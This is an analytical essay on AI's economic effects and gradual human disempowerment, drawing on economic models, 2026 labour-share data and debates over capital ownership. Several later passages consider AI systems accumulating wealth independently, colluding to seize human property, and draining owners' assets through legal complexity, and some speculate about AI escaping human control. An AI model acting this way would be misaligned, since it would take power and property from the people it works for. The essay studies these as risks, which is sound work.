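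People who build AI expect more of it than other workers do. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked people how much of their own job AI could take on by 2030. More than half of Anthropic's staff said 80% or more, compared with only 5% of US workers. The staff know more about unreleased models, but their jobs involve an unusual amount of software and research. Hinton's mistake shows the risk of applying their answer to everyone else's job.

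### Software, research and the work that is hard to measure

Software is the field where AI has already changed many people's daily work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed an eightfold increase in the amount of code Anthropic's researchers produce. The increase could mean that AI has made coding at least 23 times faster, but that the extra code adds little because other work holds projects up. Or it could mean that AI has sped up coding by much less, but that the extra code is very valuable.

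If the first explanation is right, it shows why the word "every" matters in the threshold's definition. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and the other half on work AI can't help with. Even if coding took no time, she would finish her projects only twice as fast, and her company would still need her.

METR has since measured the pace of research at Anthropic by examining internal data and interviewing employees for about eleven weeks. It published its findings on November 5, 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered that figure very uncertain, and it was confident that faster growth in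 computing power was not the cause, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The finding exceeded the forecast of Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, as the blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If progress towards the threshold doubled in speed and stayed at that pace, the 16 years from now until 2042 would shrink to eight. This is only an illustration, because the researchers who gave the 2042 date may already have allowed for some acceleration, and Anthropic is only one company.

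The figure itself is also uncertain. Infobae reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement, and the earlier period used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders have to rely more on METR's judgment. Employees' own estimates were far higher, at around 12 times their normal productivity, but METR considered these informal answers very weak evidence.

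People still direct this research and mostly use AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. By this account, AI has not crossed the threshold even in the work its developers know best, but it is shortening the time until it might.

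The evidence is thinner for long, loosely specified work. METR estimates the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. According to Todd, most forecasters expected models to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and the models reached it in April. But these tasks have a clear end point, whereas a minister reforming a health service must decide what counts as success, keep the support of allies for years and notice when the original plan no longer makes sense. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI can solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. High benchmark scores can't rule this out, because benchmarks only test tasks with answers that someone can mark.

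None of these measures involves a robot, so they give no direct evidence that machines can repair a burst pipe or lift a frail patient out of bed. The strong threshold includes such work, and success in software and mathematics is a poor guide to it. But if robotics lags, people might still have work and no longer be in charge, since an AI that plans a building site could employ people to lay the bricks.

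### Mathematics as a test case

AI has recently passed some of the hardest tests of quality in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the flow of liquids and gases. Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. A single agent would have needed about a century, so the result was fast but not necessarily cheap.

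On October 6, the company released 722 papers, grouped into 372 families of results. Three were later withdrawn, according to The Indian Express' *Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee*. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, as Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports.

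Alpöge still made an important choice when he picked the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, some of which he admits he does not yet fully understand. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compares the pair to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

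Checking also still requires human judgment, because Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, and a person has to confirm that this statement is the real problem. Even so, mathematics is an unusually favourable case for keeping control, because people can verify a result without following the reasoning, whereas a minister has no equivalent tool for checking an economic forecast.

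Mathematicians also face choices about what their field values. Brian Conrad, a Stanford mathematician, called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the hypothesis, wrote its rules before such AI existed and has not decided whether to award the prize. Many of the more than 20 mathematicians interviewed for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* argued that solving open problems is only one of their field's aims. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and then joined OpenAI's safety team, was more pessimistic and expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" very soon at what professional mathematicians currently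 do.

People may stop making these choices if no one trains to make them anymore. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three mathematics students at MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*, about 70% thought they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics since mid-July, and 9% more likely. Aaj Tak reports that about 76% felt less motivated to work on hard problems and 55% disliked using AI in their research.

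The survey recorded expectations during a few turbulent months, and the most worried people may have been the most likely to respond. Some who expected to leave will stay. But if many leave, in twenty years too few people could have the experience to choose an approach as Alpöge did, or to notice that a program has proved the wrong statement. People could then lose their influence over mathematics before AI can make every choice in it well.

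AI companies already have influence in mathematics that the field's own institutions can't easily limit. VietNamNet's *76% nhà toán học trẻ tính đường bỏ nghề* reports that senior mathematical bodies have met to issue rules on the use of AI, but that OpenAI doesn't have to follow them. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a total of $15 million for a fund to support mathematicians, and OpenAI has set up an advisory group. In the survey, 69% of respondents feared that research funding would move from universities to private AI companies. If it does, those companies will increasingly decide which problems are worth solving. Humans would still be making that decision, so this would not be disenfranchisement in Bales's sense unless the companies left it to their models too.

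## Why would being outperformed at every task cost people their economic weight?

Even if AI outperformed everyone at every task, people could still find work. Two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything, as long as each does the work in which it has a comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than anyone else would.

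Suppose an AI system can produce 20 circuit designs or see 10 patients in an hour, while a doctor can produce 1 design or see 2 patients. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up 2 designs for each patient it sees, while the doctor gives up only half a design. If the AI's owner gives her 2 designs for seeing 2 patients, she ends the hour with twice as many designs as she could have made herself. The owner also comes out 2 designs ahead, because the AI would have made 4 fewer designs if it had seen those patients.

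The economics blogger Noah Smith applies this principle to AI in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that it will always need compute (computing capacity), which human brains don't need. In his example, an AI using a certain amount of compute creates $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor and $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor creates $200. The compute is better used for engineering, so the human doctor keeps her job. Smith argues that cheaper compute wouldn't change this, because a richer society would also find more valuable uses for it. Wages might even rise, since very rich customers would readily pay $300 for a haircut.

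Smith claims only that this could happen. It requires a limit on AI that doesn't apply equally to people, such as the difficulty of building chip factories. If companies could always turn more land and energy into more compute, they might outbid people for both.

### What comparative advantage leaves open

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage that someone can live on. The doctor won't accept less than 1 design an hour, because she can make that herself, and the AI's owner won't pay more than 4. Suppose a day's food, rent and electricity cost as much as 40 designs. Even at 4 designs an hour, she earns only 32 in eight hours. She is better off trading, but she can't live on her pay.

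If the AI becomes ten times as fast at both jobs, it still gives up 2 designs for every patient, so the doctor can still earn at most 4 designs an hour. The AI's output, however, rises from 20 designs an hour to 200.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that wages probably will fall that far in the long run. He treats AGI as a huge addition to the supply of labour and assumes that output also depends on something investment can't increase, such as land. Output is then proportional to

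L^a · K^b · R^c, with a + b + c = 1,

where L is labour, including AGI, K is capital such as factories and roads, and R is the fixed resource. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of g while the resource and the technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by g^(−c). For example, if c is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital cuts the wage by half.

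Barnett thinks better technology may make up for this for many years, but he doubts that it can do so forever, because innovation eventually runs into physical limits. In January 2025 he guessed that there was a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These guesses cover only wages, and people could also live on dividends or state payments.

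Horses are the best-known example of workers who lost their jobs despite having a comparative advantage. In an example from *Learning more from horse employment history*, a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, and each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But the farmer is better off without the horse if keeping it costs more than the profit on that freight.

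For a long time, people who predicted the end of the working horse were wrong. English railways destroyed long-distance coaching, but the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901 because passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations. The internal combustion engine, however, could eventually replace horses in nearly every job, and by 1960 the US horse population was 85% below its peak. This suggests that a long history of technology creating new work does little to protect workers from a machine that can do the new work too.

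The comparison with horses has limits. The economist Wassily Leontief used it in 1966 to warn about technology's effect on workers, but the mass unemployment he feared hasn't come. Tractors made horse feed cheaper, but they did less to reduce the cost of stables, vets and the farmer's time. AGI could lower the cost of living more broadly, so a low wage might buy more. Unlike horses, people also own property and vote. Smith expects most governments to limit AI's use of energy rather than let their citizens starve.

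### Restrepo's model

People could earn enough to live on and still lose their economic weight. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, shows how in *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), a mathematical model of an economy with AGI. People or computers can do any kind of work, and the amount done is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is human labour, Q is the compute devoted to that work, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. Restrepo defines AGI as the point at which α is finite for every kind of work, so that enough compute can replace anyone. He also assumes that the total supply of compute grows without limit.

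He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. He suggests this may include producing energy, advancing science, making decisions and maintaining national security. Supplementary work can stay at the same level, at a bounded price, while the economy grows. His suggested examples are crafts, hospitality, design and the work of judges.

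Restrepo proves that computers eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If only people repaired power lines, for example, repairs would become scarcer and more expensive as AI expanded everything else, until using compute for them became worthwhile too. This is consistent with comparative advantage, which doesn't require AI to leave any bottleneck entirely to people. Ricardo's original theory of trade between two countries requires only one of them to specialise. A large enough country can produce both goods and set their relative price, and AI is the large country in Restrepo's model.

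Before AGI, compute and human skill can multiply each other's effect, as when a faster computer makes an engineer more productive. Once computers do all the bottleneck work, the two simply add up. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = A·(Q + H).

Here Q is the total supply of compute, A is the output from one more unit of compute, and H is the amount of compute needed to replace all human workers. If people still do some supplementary work, that work adds another term, which is smaller than the cost of doing the same work with compute.

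The wage of a person with skill s follows from this:

W(s) = A·CEU(s),

where CEU(s), the person's "compute-equivalent units", is the compute needed to replace them in the most computationally demanding work they can do. In the example of the doctor, the AI needs a fifth of an hour to see her 2 patients, and in that time it could have produced 4 designs. Her wage is therefore 4 designs, the most its owner would ever pay. People in supplementary work that nobody automates earn less than the compute needed to replace them would cost. If they earned more, employers would switch to AI.

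Labour's share of income is then

H/(Q + H).

H stays bounded because there are only so many people, while Q keeps growing, so the share tends to zero.

For example, suppose that output starts at 100, total wages are 60, and output grows by 20% a year while wages stay the same.

| Year | Output | Wages | Other income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 249 | 60 | 189 | 24% |
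| 10 | 619 | 60 | 559 | 9.7% |
| 20 | 3,834 | 60 | 3,774 | 1.6% |

Nobody is poorer after 20 years, and anyone who owns part of the machines is much richer. But workers have lost nearly all the leverage a general strike gives them today, because a strike by every worker in year 20 would reduce output by only 1.6%. Restrepo points out that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, whereas in his model they "would not be missed".

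Under the model, there is also reason to expect the limit to be far away. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. Even on the lower estimate, eight billion brains perform about 80,000 times as many operations a second as those computers. If replacing a person took as much compute as a brain, labour's share under the formula would still be close to 100% today. On the largest long-run estimate of computing power he cites, 10^54 operations a second, human labour would be a negligible fraction of the total.

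How fast the economy approaches that point depends on the growth of compute, which Restrepo assumes rather than explains. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of his paper, note that yearly gains in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% in 2015–2018. They also cite an analysis which found that, for many tasks computer vision can already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. But they also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Such progress could speed up the decline in labour's share by reducing the compute needed to replace a person.

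### Could wages be higher than before AGI?

In Restrepo's model, workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as they did before it. To prove this, he imagines a small, representative group of workers moving to a zone without AGI, where they produce things the old way and earn their old wages. If those wages were higher than what the same workers add to the AGI economy, the move would increase total output. But Restrepo assumes that competitive markets already maximize total output, so the move can't increase it. Total wages must therefore be at least as high as before.

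If AI also does scientific research, the resulting technology makes each hour of human work more productive, so wages can keep rising for as long as technology improves. Labour's share of income still tends to zero, because output grows faster than wages, driven by the growing supply of compute as well as by better technology.

These results apply to workers as a group, so a translator could lose out even if the average worker gained. They also assume that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land or rare minerals, people in the zone without AGI would have to compete for them with the AI economy, and the proof no longer holds. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI could help expand the supply of land and energy.

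Thompson and colleagues also object that Restrepo compares an economy without any such automation to one with complete automation, when today's workers are already somewhere in between. Many of them earn good wages because machines do the routine parts of their jobs and leave them the expert parts. The discussants cite historical evidence that wages fall when automation takes over workers' most expert tasks. They also doubt that employers would keep paying people what their work is worth if the owners of AI companies gained overwhelming political power.

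In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the move from partial to full automation. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do more of these tasks each year. They simulate four scenarios, all starting from a labour share of 66%.

| Scenario | Progress of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
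| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks at once, with a long tail of harder ones | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment in machines. When companies add machines, the tasks that only people can do become more valuable, because all the other work depends on them. When machines become able to do new tasks, displaced workers compete for the tasks that remain. If automation advances far enough ahead of investment, those tasks no longer provide enough work for everyone, and some people have to do jobs that a machine could do just as well. At that point, employers pay a worker only as much as they pay for a machine. This can happen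 while people are still indispensable for some tasks. In the fourth scenario, investment eventually catches up, people become scarce again and wages recover.

With the values Korinek and Suh chose, wages after the collapse are a little over a third of their starting level. This is consistent with Restrepo's result, because in Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages after full automation are the same as they would be if machines did no work. Partial automation raises wages above that level, and full automation brings them back down. Wages therefore end up far below today's level, but no lower than in a world without machines.

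The collapse isn't inevitable. Korinek and Suh find that wages could rise forever if enough tasks always remained too complex for machines, and that automating research could raise pay as well as output. But a fixed resource such as minerals worsens the outlook for wages. If minerals receive 10% of income in their business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years and labor is no longer scarce after 25, even though some tasks always remain for people.

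### Would people keep paying for human work?

Customers may want a person for some jobs no matter how good machines are at them. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, presents this "relational sector" as the first candidate for what will remain scarce. Thompson and colleagues give athletes as an example. People watch a race to see other people struggle and win, so no amount of compute can replace the runners.

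Restrepo thinks people overestimate how often customers would insist on a human. He doubts that a patient would choose a human therapist over a tireless team of superhuman AI therapists that knew the patient perfectly. Parents would be unlikely to refuse better medical treatment for a sick child because a human wasn't providing it. On his view, a preference for people only means that it takes more compute to win customers over. Human pay in such jobs could be high, but the cost of that compute would still limit it.

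He is probably right about much of medicine, and Thompson and colleagues are probably right about sport. Labour's share of income doesn't tend to zero if even a modest part of spending goes to work that nothing can replace. If people in the example above always spent 10% of their income on live sport, handmade furniture and human company, and all of it became wages, then after 20 years wages would be 383 instead of 60, and the labour share would be 10% instead of 1.6%. Korinek and Suh similarly conclude that wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything, provided society reserves enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priests and judges, for people.

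Much depends on whether this spending would keep up with income. Thompson and colleagues note that as people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on things like healthcare, entertainment and education, and people might still do some of that work. *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives the less encouraging precedent of horses, which people still keep, largely for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

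Even a prosperous relational sector might give people little influence over events. If every athlete and singer went on strike, stadiums and concert halls would close, but laboratories, power stations and armies would keep operating. Keeping humans as judges and lawmakers could preserve real influence, but it would come from their legal authority rather than the economy's need for their labour. The sector's income would also depend on customers having money to spend, which would depend on who owned the machines.

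### What the figures for 2026 show

Labour's share of output in US businesses outside farming fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). By the third quarter it was 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947 (The Tribune, 2026, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) had first estimated a lower share for the second quarter, 52.8%, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

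The decline in labour's share fits Restrepo's theory, but the pace of change doesn't suggest that AGI-style growth has begun. Labour's share has fallen by about 13 percentage points in 66 years, whereas in the worked example it falls by 10 points in the first year. Output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% in the third quarter, far below 20%.

A broader measure is also at a record low. Workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, down from a peak of about 58% in 1970, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn't—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. Corporate profits reached a record 13.2%, compared with 9% in the year before the pandemic. Economists attribute the long decline in workers' share to cheaper computing, globalisation, weaker unions and the rise of a few very productive firms. Most of the decline happened before modern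 AI, and the economist Gregory Daco thinks that even the recent productivity gains predate it, as quoted in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026).

Part of the latest fall in the labour share may also come from how statisticians measure it. The economist Joel Prakken considers a falling labour share the surest sign that companies are adopting AI agents, and looked for one in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026). He points out that the official figure counts taxes such as customs duties as part of output, though neither workers nor owners receive them, and US customs duties have recently surged. Excluding those taxes, he finds that the share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, but did not fall between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and early 2026. His data end before the latest record low.

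Workers can keep their leverage even as labour's share of income falls. As long as production can't continue without people, a strike can do far more damage than that share suggests. A growing number of employers who could manage without workers would be better evidence that they had lost it.

This will most likely appear first among young people in jobs that AI can partly do. *Why I'm worried about job loss* describes an analysis of US payroll records by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The analysis found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI since late 2022, while employment of experienced workers in those occupations held steady or grew. One explanation is that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than judgment from years on the job. In an August 2026 paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the employment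 gap between young workers in the most exposed jobs and their peers at 19%.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Interest rates and other economic conditions could explain part of the decline. If AI is the main cause, these occupations could later run short of experienced people, just as mathematics might.

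Software offers a more direct test of what happens when AI speeds up only part of a job. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads didn't rise to match. This is what we would expect from Korinek and Suh's model while people still do some essential tasks. For now, the people who decide what to build, test it and find users may be worth more to their employers.

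So far, these figures fit both a future in which people always have essential work and one in which they soon run out of it. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise at first both under business as usual and when AI takes over every task within 20 years. Restrepo's model suggests that a sudden drop in pay for a group of workers would be a more telling sign. This should happen when AI learns the last task they could do better or more cheaply and there is plenty of compute to run it, because they would have no other scarce skill to fall back on.

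## Could people keep their influence by owning the machines?

People could still own the machines that replace them at work. Shareholders can vote to replace a chief executive even if they couldn't do the job themselves. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson uses this point to dispute the claim that people would lose their economic power along with their wages. He argues that if AI systems earn nothing, all income comes from capital and goes to the humans who own it. Those owners wouldn't need to understand the new economy, because superhuman AI could invest their money for them.

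Davidson thinks people could keep most of the money even if AI systems earned wages. Companies can copy an AI worker whenever they have the compute to run it, so the copies might compete until their pay barely covered the cost of that compute, leaving them nothing to save. If they earned more, governments could take more than half of it in tax and give it to people. He accepts that only a small fraction of people own much capital, so he expects economic power to end up with a few humans.

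David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, replied that by the same reasoning companies could never grow, because competition pushes their revenue down towards their costs. Yet some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage, and he expects the same of some AI systems. But a company's surplus belongs to its shareholders, so AI systems could threaten human owners in this way only if they can keep what they earn.

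### Who would get the income

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ask how the income would be divided among people. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A carpenter has only two hands, so a third hammer is less useful to her than the first two. As the rich accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less, and carpenters' wages rise because carpenters are scarcer relative to hammers. If the number of hammers doubles and the return on each falls by more than half, the owners as a group earn less than before.

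Full automation removes this check, because a robot that swings the hammer itself doesn't need a carpenter. As in Restrepo's model, the owners' share of income then approaches 100%, and each person's income depends almost entirely on what they own. Trammell and Patel give these figures for American households' holdings of publicly traded shares in 2023:

| Households, by wealth | Share of all holdings |
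|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes, and an ordinary house doesn't help build robots or run data centres.

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, and the highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that after full automation the coefficient would settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. If the rich continued to save more and earn more, it would keep rising. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, importing equipment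 that makes their plentiful labour more productive.

The rich earn higher returns partly because some of the best investments are closed to everyone else. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today, according to Trammell and Patel. Duvenaud made a similar point to Davidson in 2025, when most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were.

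That has partly changed. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its offering for ordinary investors. OpenAI expects to list in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls*. But Anthropic was already worth about $1.1 trillion when ordinary investors could first buy its shares, so the gains up to that point went to earlier investors.

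Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They want the tax to be global because investors could easily avoid a national one. An investor who earns 5% a year and invests all her earnings in a lower-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much capital there as in the country she is leaving, but only one year if she earns 100%.

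### Would capital take everything?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that the owners' share could rise a long way but doubts that it would reach 100%. Unless machines can replace people perfectly in every task, capital would have to outgrow wages forever. Investors keep adding machines only as long as

return on one more machine > depreciation + the return savers demand for waiting.

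He puts the return that savers demand at 3–5% a year. The newest AI hardware could lose 30% of its value a year, because next year's chips make this year's obsolete. On these figures, a new machine would have to return at least 33% a year, no matter how many machines already existed. If the return ever fell below that, the stock of machines would stop growing, perhaps with owners receiving 70% or 80% of all income.

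This also challenges Restrepo's result, since he assumes that compute grows without limit. But obsolescence is probably a smaller obstacle than the 30% figure suggests. A chip loses its value because the same money now buys a better one, so computing capacity can keep growing even if spending on it doesn't. Even workers who still received 20% or 30% of income might have little leverage if machines could keep production going during a strike.

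Albrecht also argues that a capital tax would hurt workers. Suppose savers insist on a return of 5% after tax and the government takes half. Machines must then earn 10% before tax, so companies buy fewer of them, and wages fall because each worker has less equipment to work with. This is a serious problem while most people live on wages. But Trammell and Patel's reason for redistributing capital itself, rather than just income, is to keep economic power widely spread, and the effect on wages is less relevant to that goal.

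The technology analyst Ben Thompson asks in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* why ownership would matter if robots could meet every material desire. It might not matter for living standards, but it would still matter for influence, because a person who has everything she wants but owns nothing has no vote at a shareholders' meeting and no investment to withdraw. Thompson also finds it implausible that AI so capable would remain under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. If he is right about that, human owners are less secure than Trammell and Patel assume.

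### How old fortunes fall behind

Landowners seemed to have every advantage when the Industrial Revolution began. They controlled politics and held most of the capital, which factories and railways needed in huge amounts. Within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force, even where nobody took their land by violence. The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks human owners of capital could lose their position in a similar way.

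The most valuable capital changed from farmland to factories, and Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital too. Investors can't buy a piece of everything, because much of the growth happens in new firms that no index fund covers. Many industrialists started with a small loan and a single factory or mine, then paid for the next one out of their profits, so outside investors had little chance to buy in.

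Landowners also couldn't claim all of the new wealth through rent. They could charge a tenant farmer nearly all of the surplus because they knew what a field would yield, but they didn't know how much a steel mill on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the profit. Millidge expects AI systems to gain wealth of their own in this way, because they will understand the new businesses better than the humans who finance them. Even if only 1% of the owners' share passed to newcomers in each round of investment, the original owners would have about half of the total after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents today probably keep less than half of the value in each round, in which case their share would fall below 1% within seven rounds.

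But the industrialists who displaced the landowners were human too, so humanity's share of wealth stayed at 100%. A reader commenting on the LessWrong essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* adds that aristocrats were individuals, with no coherent class interest in stopping industry. A duke who sold land to buy railway shares could do very well while dukes in general declined. The landowners' decline is therefore stronger evidence that today's rich could lose influence than that all humans could, since that would also require AI systems to build up wealth independently.

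Davidson also replies that landowners had no superhuman advisers. People with AI to invest for them could move into new industries as quickly as anyone, and he thinks this would fail only if the AI were badly misaligned with its clients. That is a strong answer to the problem of finding good investments, but people also have to live on their returns, while an AI that invests for itself could reinvest nearly all of its returns.

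Suppose people's wealth and all other wealth both earn 25% a year, but people spend a fifth of their returns. Their wealth then grows by 20% a year, while the rest, fully reinvested, grows by 25%.

| Year | Human-directed wealth (start = 1) | Other wealth (start = 1) | Ratio, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 9.3 | 66% |
| 25 | 95 | 265 | 36% |
| 50 | 9,100 | 70,000 | 13% |
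| 100 | 83 million | 4.9 billion | 1.7% |

After 50 years people are 9,100 times richer, but the ratio of their wealth to all other wealth has fallen to 13% of its starting value. If they owned 90% of all wealth at the start, they would own 54% after 50 years and 13% after 100. They would lose relative power while having extremely high living standards. Millidge likewise expects that people could live far better than today while their share shrinks towards zero.

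The gap isn't inevitable, because people who become 9,100 times richer don't have to keep spending a fifth of their returns. An owner who starts with $1 million and spends $50,000 a year would still have about 80% of her original position relative to the AI after 50 years. Someone who starts with $100,000 and needs the whole $25,000 return to live on would still have $100,000, which by then would be negligible compared with the AI's wealth. Owning capital can therefore preserve the influence of people rich enough to reinvest most of their returns. Trammell and Patel similarly conclude that the future would belong to those who start out richest and save the most.

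### Could AI systems own property?

Whether people can keep their influence through ownership depends on whether AI systems can keep what they earn. Davidson doesn't see why competition would push people to let them, since an owner can have AI run her business without supervision and still own it. Millidge agrees that people have little direct economic incentive to build fully independent AI agents. He thinks such agents are more likely to come from mistakes, hostile people, or companies that gradually give their AI more autonomy.

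Some people propose property rights for AI, to give it a stake in the legal system or to let it trade. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects that AI systems would then end up with all the capital, even if everyone respected human property, because AI that tried to maximise its returns would earn the most. He also thinks AI systems that owned property might eventually agree to seize human wealth while respecting one another's, much as societies have often taken the property of rich groups that had lost their power. Giving AI a stake in the legal system would protect people only if AI systems couldn't make an exception for human property.

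In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit points out that human ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it, as would a ban on AI ownership. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state, and asked why living on capital would make that more dangerous. Duvenaud replied that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Everyone would be in the pensioner's position once nobody could earn a wage.

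Owners could also lose their wealth without anyone breaking the law. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a comment on LessWrong, describes an imaginary version of the French Revolution in which some nobles make the laws so complex and the finances so full of loopholes that the others lose everything through "due process rather than violence". AI systems that write contracts and manage funds could do the same to human owners, who might not be able to tell where their money had gone.

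### Owning without controlling

Even a reliable income in a person's name may not give them any influence. Kulveit's example is HM Revenue & Customs, which collects British taxes on behalf of the King. The medieval monarchs who began collecting customs had a lot of say in what people paid and how the money was spent, but the King today has very little say in either. Another participant in the discussion objected that British monarchs were forced to give up their power, rather than losing it gradually without a fight. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after they defied Parliament. Owners might therefore keep control until somebody forces them to give it up.

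Shareholders already have limited control over the companies they own. Millidge notes that managers know far more about a business than its investors do, and that an investor with shares in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any one of them. He expects the problem to become much worse when AI systems run companies faster than people can follow.

Anthropic's share structure, set out in its October 2026 filing to go public, is designed to separate ownership from control. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes five classes of shares, three of which matter most here.

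| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| F (a single share) | The seven co-founders jointly | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |

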